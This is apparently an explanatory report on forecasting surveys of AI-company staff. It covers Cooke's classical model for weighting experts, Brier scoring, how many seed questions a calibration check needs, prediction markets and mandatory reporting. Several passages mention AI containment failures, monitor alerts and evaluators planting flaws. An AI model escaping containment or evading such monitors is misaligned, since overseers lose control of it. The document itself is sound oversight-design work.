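Repeating the question about containment failures could help reveal any that the company has not disclosed. If the median panellist in April sees an 80% chance that a break-in happened last quarter and the company has disclosed none, the evaluator has a reason to look for one. The company might refuse to allow the question for the same reason.

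### Cooke's classical model

The organisers then have to combine 60 people's answers. They could take the mean, which gives everyone equal weight, or the median. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a third method, the classical model, which gives more weight to people who have done well on questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

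Panellists first answer seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the panellists don't. At an AI company, the questions might include how many alerts the monitors raised last month, or how a released model scored when testers reran an old benchmark. For each question, panellists give a low, middle and high value, as in the main survey. If they are well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below their low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above their high values.

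Suppose there are N seed questions. Let p₁ to p₄ be those four expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually fall in each range. The analyst computes:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score is higher for people who give narrow ranges. A person's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

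For example, two engineers each answer 20 seed questions. The true answers fall in the first engineer's four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, so her T is 1.8 and her calibration score is 0.62. For the second engineer, the counts are 3, 7, 6 and 4, so his T is 9.3 and his calibration score is 0.026. He gave narrower ranges, so his information score is 1.8 and hers is 1.0. Multiplying each engineer's two scores gives 0.62 for her and 0.046 for him, so she gets 93% of the weight and he gets 7%. The answers fall in her two middle ranges 16 times and in his 13 times, so a difference of three questions accounts for most of the gap in weight.

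The answers to seed questions about AI also tend to share a cause, such as one unexpectedly strong model. A well-calibrated engineer can then get several wrong at once and look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

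### Do the weights improve the forecast?

In early tests, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two flaws in the comparison. The analysts judged the forecasts with the same formula and on the same questions that they had used to set the weights.

Researchers later tested weighting by setting the weights on some seed questions and scoring the forecasts on others. Colson and Cooke report that the early results were mixed. Robert Clemen found the weighted forecast ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that such tests were biased against weighting because they left out one question at a time when setting the weights. When they left out larger groups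 of questions, they found weighting ahead in 26 of 33 newer studies.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, and weighted forecasts scored higher in 42 of them. Their average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges more than made up for this. Cooke helped to test his own method, and the overall score still combines calibration and information, as the method does.

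Their results for simple accuracy are more useful to a survey organiser. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted method that averaged the experts' whole distributions and then took the median. Most of the improvement came from using the whole distributions, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

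Averaging the ends of people's ranges is a related mistake. If one engineer expects AI to lead 30% to 40% of research tasks and another expects 60% to 70%, the averaged range is 45% to 55%, which both consider very unlikely. The organisers should instead average the probabilities the engineers give to each possible share, which keeps both ranges in the result.

The case for weights is weaker outside Cooke's collection. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study of COVID-19 predictions, reports that weighting human forecasts of deaths made them better or worse depending on how the researchers filled in missing answers. For forecasts of cases, the two kinds of weighting scored about the same under one of those methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used AI models as the experts, found that equal weighting was competitive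 when all the models were strong and that Cooke's weights helped more when some were unreliable.

Some experts really are better forecasters than others, at least in Cooke's data. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers between the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the gaps between good and bad forecasters. But the method did best where it gave all the weight to one person. A staff survey could hardly publish one employee's opinion as the company's forecast, and that employee would be an obvious target for pressure.

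In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding", and the seed questions would lengthen an already long survey. A sensible plan is to publish the median for percent-chance questions, because a few extreme answers can't move it far, and the equally weighted distribution for numerical questions. The organisers could calculate Cooke's weights privately and adopt them if they produce better forecasts over several years.

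### One round from answers to scores

The next table covers the four percent-chance questions for 31 March, with five panellists instead of 60 to keep the arithmetic short. The weights come from earlier seed questions. The simple rule is a forecast the organisers made from past trends and frequencies before the round.

| | Benchmark | Threshold | Containment failure | Delayed release | Brier score |
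|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A (weight 45%) | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.205 |
| Engineer B (25%) | 20% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0.120 |
| Engineer C (20%) | 15% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0.193 |
| Engineer D (5%) | 60% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 0.273 |
| Engineer E (5%) | 30% | 50% | 80% | 45% | 0.146 |
| Mean | 27% | 42% | 58% | 18% | 0.155 |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.143 |
| Weighted mean | 17% | 31% | 62% | 14% | 0.167 |
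| Simple rule | 15% | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0.139 |
| Outcome | No | Yes | Yes | No | |

The median forecast for the threshold question is 40%. The company announced that a model had crossed the threshold, so the squared error is (1 − 0.40)², or 0.36. The median forecast's squared errors on the other three questions are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, and the average of all four is 0.143.

The median scored better than the average engineer's 0.187, but the simple rule did slightly better than the median, so in this round the staff added nothing to what the organisers could have worked out themselves. The weighted mean did worst of the three combined forecasts because it gave a lot of weight to engineer A, who gave the threshold only a 20% chance.

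That ranking depends on one outcome. If the company had not announced a crossing, the weighted mean would have moved from worst to best, scoring 0.072 against 0.093 for the median and 0.115 for the ordinary mean.

The same calculation can be used for numerical answers. The organisers would set a threshold in advance, such as AI leading 40% of research tasks, and use the combined distribution to find the probability that the result will exceed it.

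### How many questions does a test of calibration need?

If a well-calibrated forecaster assigns an 80% probability to each of n independent events, the share that happen has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 20 events, this is about 9 percentage points, so even if only 14 of them (70%) happened, the result would be consistent with perfect calibration. With 100 events, the standard error is 4 points.

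The survey would take a long time to collect so many. Four percent-chance questions a quarter produce 16 three-month results a year. Forecasts near 20% can be counted with those near 80%, since a 20% chance of an event is an 80% chance that it won't happen. If a quarter of the panel's forecasts are near either figure, there will be 20 such results after five years and 100 after 25. The 6- and 12-month answers add less than they seem to, because the periods overlap. For example, a containment failure in February would settle January's 3-, 6- and 12-month forecasts at once.

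The events also depend on one another. If 20 questions are only as informative as 12 independent ones, roughly as in Calleo's examples, the standard error rises from 9 points to about 12. Calleo shows that in the classical model, if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is never more informative than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked.

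Comparing people takes even more data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to judge anyone's calibration. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. The newer studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17 seed questions.

Adding short questions about scheduled internal tests would let the organisers check the forecasts sooner. Twenty more questions every three months would bring 80 results a year, and if one in four forecasts were near 80% or 20%, the organisers would have 100 such forecasts to check after five years. But an engineer who is well calibrated about routine test scores may still be badly calibrated about containment failures.

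The test is impractical for events with a 1% chance. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of a percentage point would take about 2,500 such events, which at 16 a year is more than 150 years, even if every question concerned a 1% event. The survey can still collect estimates of these risks, but the organisers should publish them separately and say that nobody can check them.

### Panels, markets and compulsory reports

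At the $200 that METR paid on average, four rounds a year with 60 panellists would cost $48,000. The evaluators would probably cost far more, since they have to sample tasks, plant flaws and read logs.

An outside panel is cheaper than a staff survey, because the Forecasting Research Institute already runs one and could add the questions about the benchmark, the threshold, containment failures and delays. Outsiders don't need an employer's permission to answer, and the panel can cover every company. But outsiders can't see unreleased models, which is the main argument for asking staff. Asking both groups the same questions would test that argument. If staff are no more accurate than outsiders after several years, the organisers could stop surveying staff.

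That comparison would also be slow. Suppose the staff's average Brier score is 0.02 better, and the difference between the two groups' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Reaching 95% confidence that the staff's advantage is real would take about 216 independent questions, or more than 13 years at 16 a year. An advantage of 0.06 would take only 24 questions.

Internal prediction markets update whenever someone trades, so their prices could reflect a failed safety test the same afternoon. In some firms, they have forecast more accurately than the firm's own experts. But a market needs enough people willing to trade on each question, and a contract on a 1% event ties up money for a tiny expected gain. The price is a single number, so it doesn't show whether everyone roughly agrees or two groups hold opposite views. A live price would also reveal confidential test results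 faster than a quarterly survey, so the company would probably keep it from the public.

Governments could instead require every company to report measures from its own records, so that the figures would not depend on anyone's mood. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies now disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. They want a federal body to set a common standard that includes automation levels for each type of task, the results of planted-flaw tests and response times. They add that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

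The law is already moving in this direction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy by having companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's recommendations of November 2026 also call for more incident reporting, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January.

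Compulsory reports would make the staff survey cheaper, because they would supply many of the outcomes needed to score its forecasts. Without them, a company could stop cooperating after an embarrassing quarter and leave the forecasts unscored. A government that can afford only one should therefore start with the reports.

Reports describe the last quarter, however, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which summarises a July 2025 expert workshop, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". Anthropic's AI-led share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and an official who saw only the February figure would have had little warning of the rise. Staff might have predicted it, but nobody has published a staff forecast from February that would show whether they did.
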